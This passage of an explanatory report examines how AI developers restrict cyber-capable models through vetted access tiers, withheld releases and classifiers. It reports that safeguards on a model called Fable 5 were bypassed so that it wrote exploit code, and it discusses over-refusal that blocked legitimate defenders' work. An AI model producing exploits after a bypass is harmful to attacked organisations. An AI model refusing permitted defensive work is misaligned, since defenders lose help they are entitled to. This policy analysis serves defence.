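Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar evidence. A smaller firm without accreditation can instead show a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work, among other things. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every access level.

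Anthropic says people who don't apply can still use the public models to review code, fix known problems and find flaws in their own source code. The bed firm's security staff could apply for Defense Access if they needed more. Their outside penetration tester would have to apply through her own firm and get separate approval to work for clients. If she applied as an individual, she could get only Defense Access.

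OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026. At first it relied on automated identity checks, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Verified defenders got fewer refusals. They still couldn't use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

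The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two levels: Daybreak Blue for everyday defence and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. By late November, OpenAI accepted applications for Red only from organisations, and its newest models kept their standard safeguards for anyone without Red access. So OpenAI, too, now decides which defenders get the most help. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported.

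OpenAI has published figures on how much the level of access matters. In an internal test, it gave models advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways to gain higher privileges. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many they completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
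| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference in this test, but the test covers the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. Blue should help more with ordinary defensive tasks. The figures measure how often a model complies. We can't tell from them how many attackers went without help, because someone GPT-5.6 Sol refuses may ask a different model.

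Google's equivalent, Fairwind, gives a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool for finding and fixing flaws, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions due-diligence checks and restrictions on dual-use tasks. For Gemini in general, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans.

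### Holding back the strongest models

A company can also delay a model or give it only to selected users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model wrote exploits so well. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The bed firm would never qualify, but it would benefit if the maker of its remote-login server got access.

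Google DeepMind (2026) also limited an earlier cyber model to governments and trusted partners in July. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the model reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The aim is to give defenders a head start, and they have used it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Open-source projects were slower and had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

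These figures don't show how long attackers had to wait for a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. By some measures the wait was much shorter, since GPT-5.5, released in late April, matched Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert tasks.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. A week later it released one, Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with much stronger safeguards. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Some security experts still doubted that the safeguards were enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

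Within days, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The safeguards had failed, but an attacker would have gained little from that failure. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it interrupts harmless programming work more often.

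Another option is to give people the model's results without letting them use it directly. Since August, business customers have been able to get a Mythos 5 scan of their code, which lists flaws and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when nobody can steer the model towards other tasks. A list of flaws would also interest an attacker, so it still matters whose code the model scans.

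### No Mythos in the September cases

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

Working safeguards could explain this, but attackers also had little opportunity. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of those nine months, and only vetted organisations had access to Mythos. Anthropic needs time to notice and investigate an operation, so it could easily have missed one that began in August. Because Opus usually answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, a failed attempt to misuse Fable could show up as use of Opus.

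One case is better evidence that restricting access works. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. But the attacker had already stolen working keys for ordinary models from an AI vendor and used them in further attacks.

The attackers in the other cases also needed only ordinary models. Without Mythos, Russian spies kept rebuilding their malware and criminals took data from about 200 customers of one software company. Protecting the strongest models probably limits how capable attackers become, but it doesn't stop them from getting help from weaker ones.

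Access checks also have gaps. People can lie about having permission, and even a genuine record of bug bounties doesn't guarantee honest use. An extortionist in one case Anthropic reported claimed to have such a record. Criminals also steal and resell access keys, so an attack can appear to come from a legitimate customer. Bans and identity checks don't stop people from using downloadable models.

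### What refusals cost defenders

In April 2026 a security specialist asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program developers use to track changes to their code. A classifier blocked the request as a violation, according to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026).

The leading models have blocked legitimate work by many defenders, according to Axios. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by people it has approved.

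Refusals do the most harm in an emergency. If the bed firm finds the gang's malware and has not applied for Defense Access, it may wait two days for a decision, while the agents in August's print-management attack reached their first victim in less than four hours. Refusals may also affect honest people more than criminals, because a criminal can switch to another AI product when one refuses, while a penetration tester whose employer allows only one has to stop. Small defenders have the most trouble, because an independent researcher can't produce certificates and audit reports as easily as a bank can.

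There are good reasons to accept some wrong refusals. They usually delay a defender by hours or days, while an attacker who gets help may harm hundreds of organisations. Refusals also hinder attackers, as they probably did some participants in RAND's trial. Much defensive work also needs no special access. Anthropic says its business customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It also says it accepted more false alarms on Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

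How much a refusal hinders attackers or defenders depends on what else they can use. If a downloadable model can do the job nearly as well, Claude's refusal does little to hinder either a criminal gang or a security tester, since both can use that model instead. Refusals matter most for work that only the strongest models can do. This is a reason to strictly block writing exploits for well-defended software, and to be less strict about explaining malware or checking for a known flaw, which weaker models can already do.
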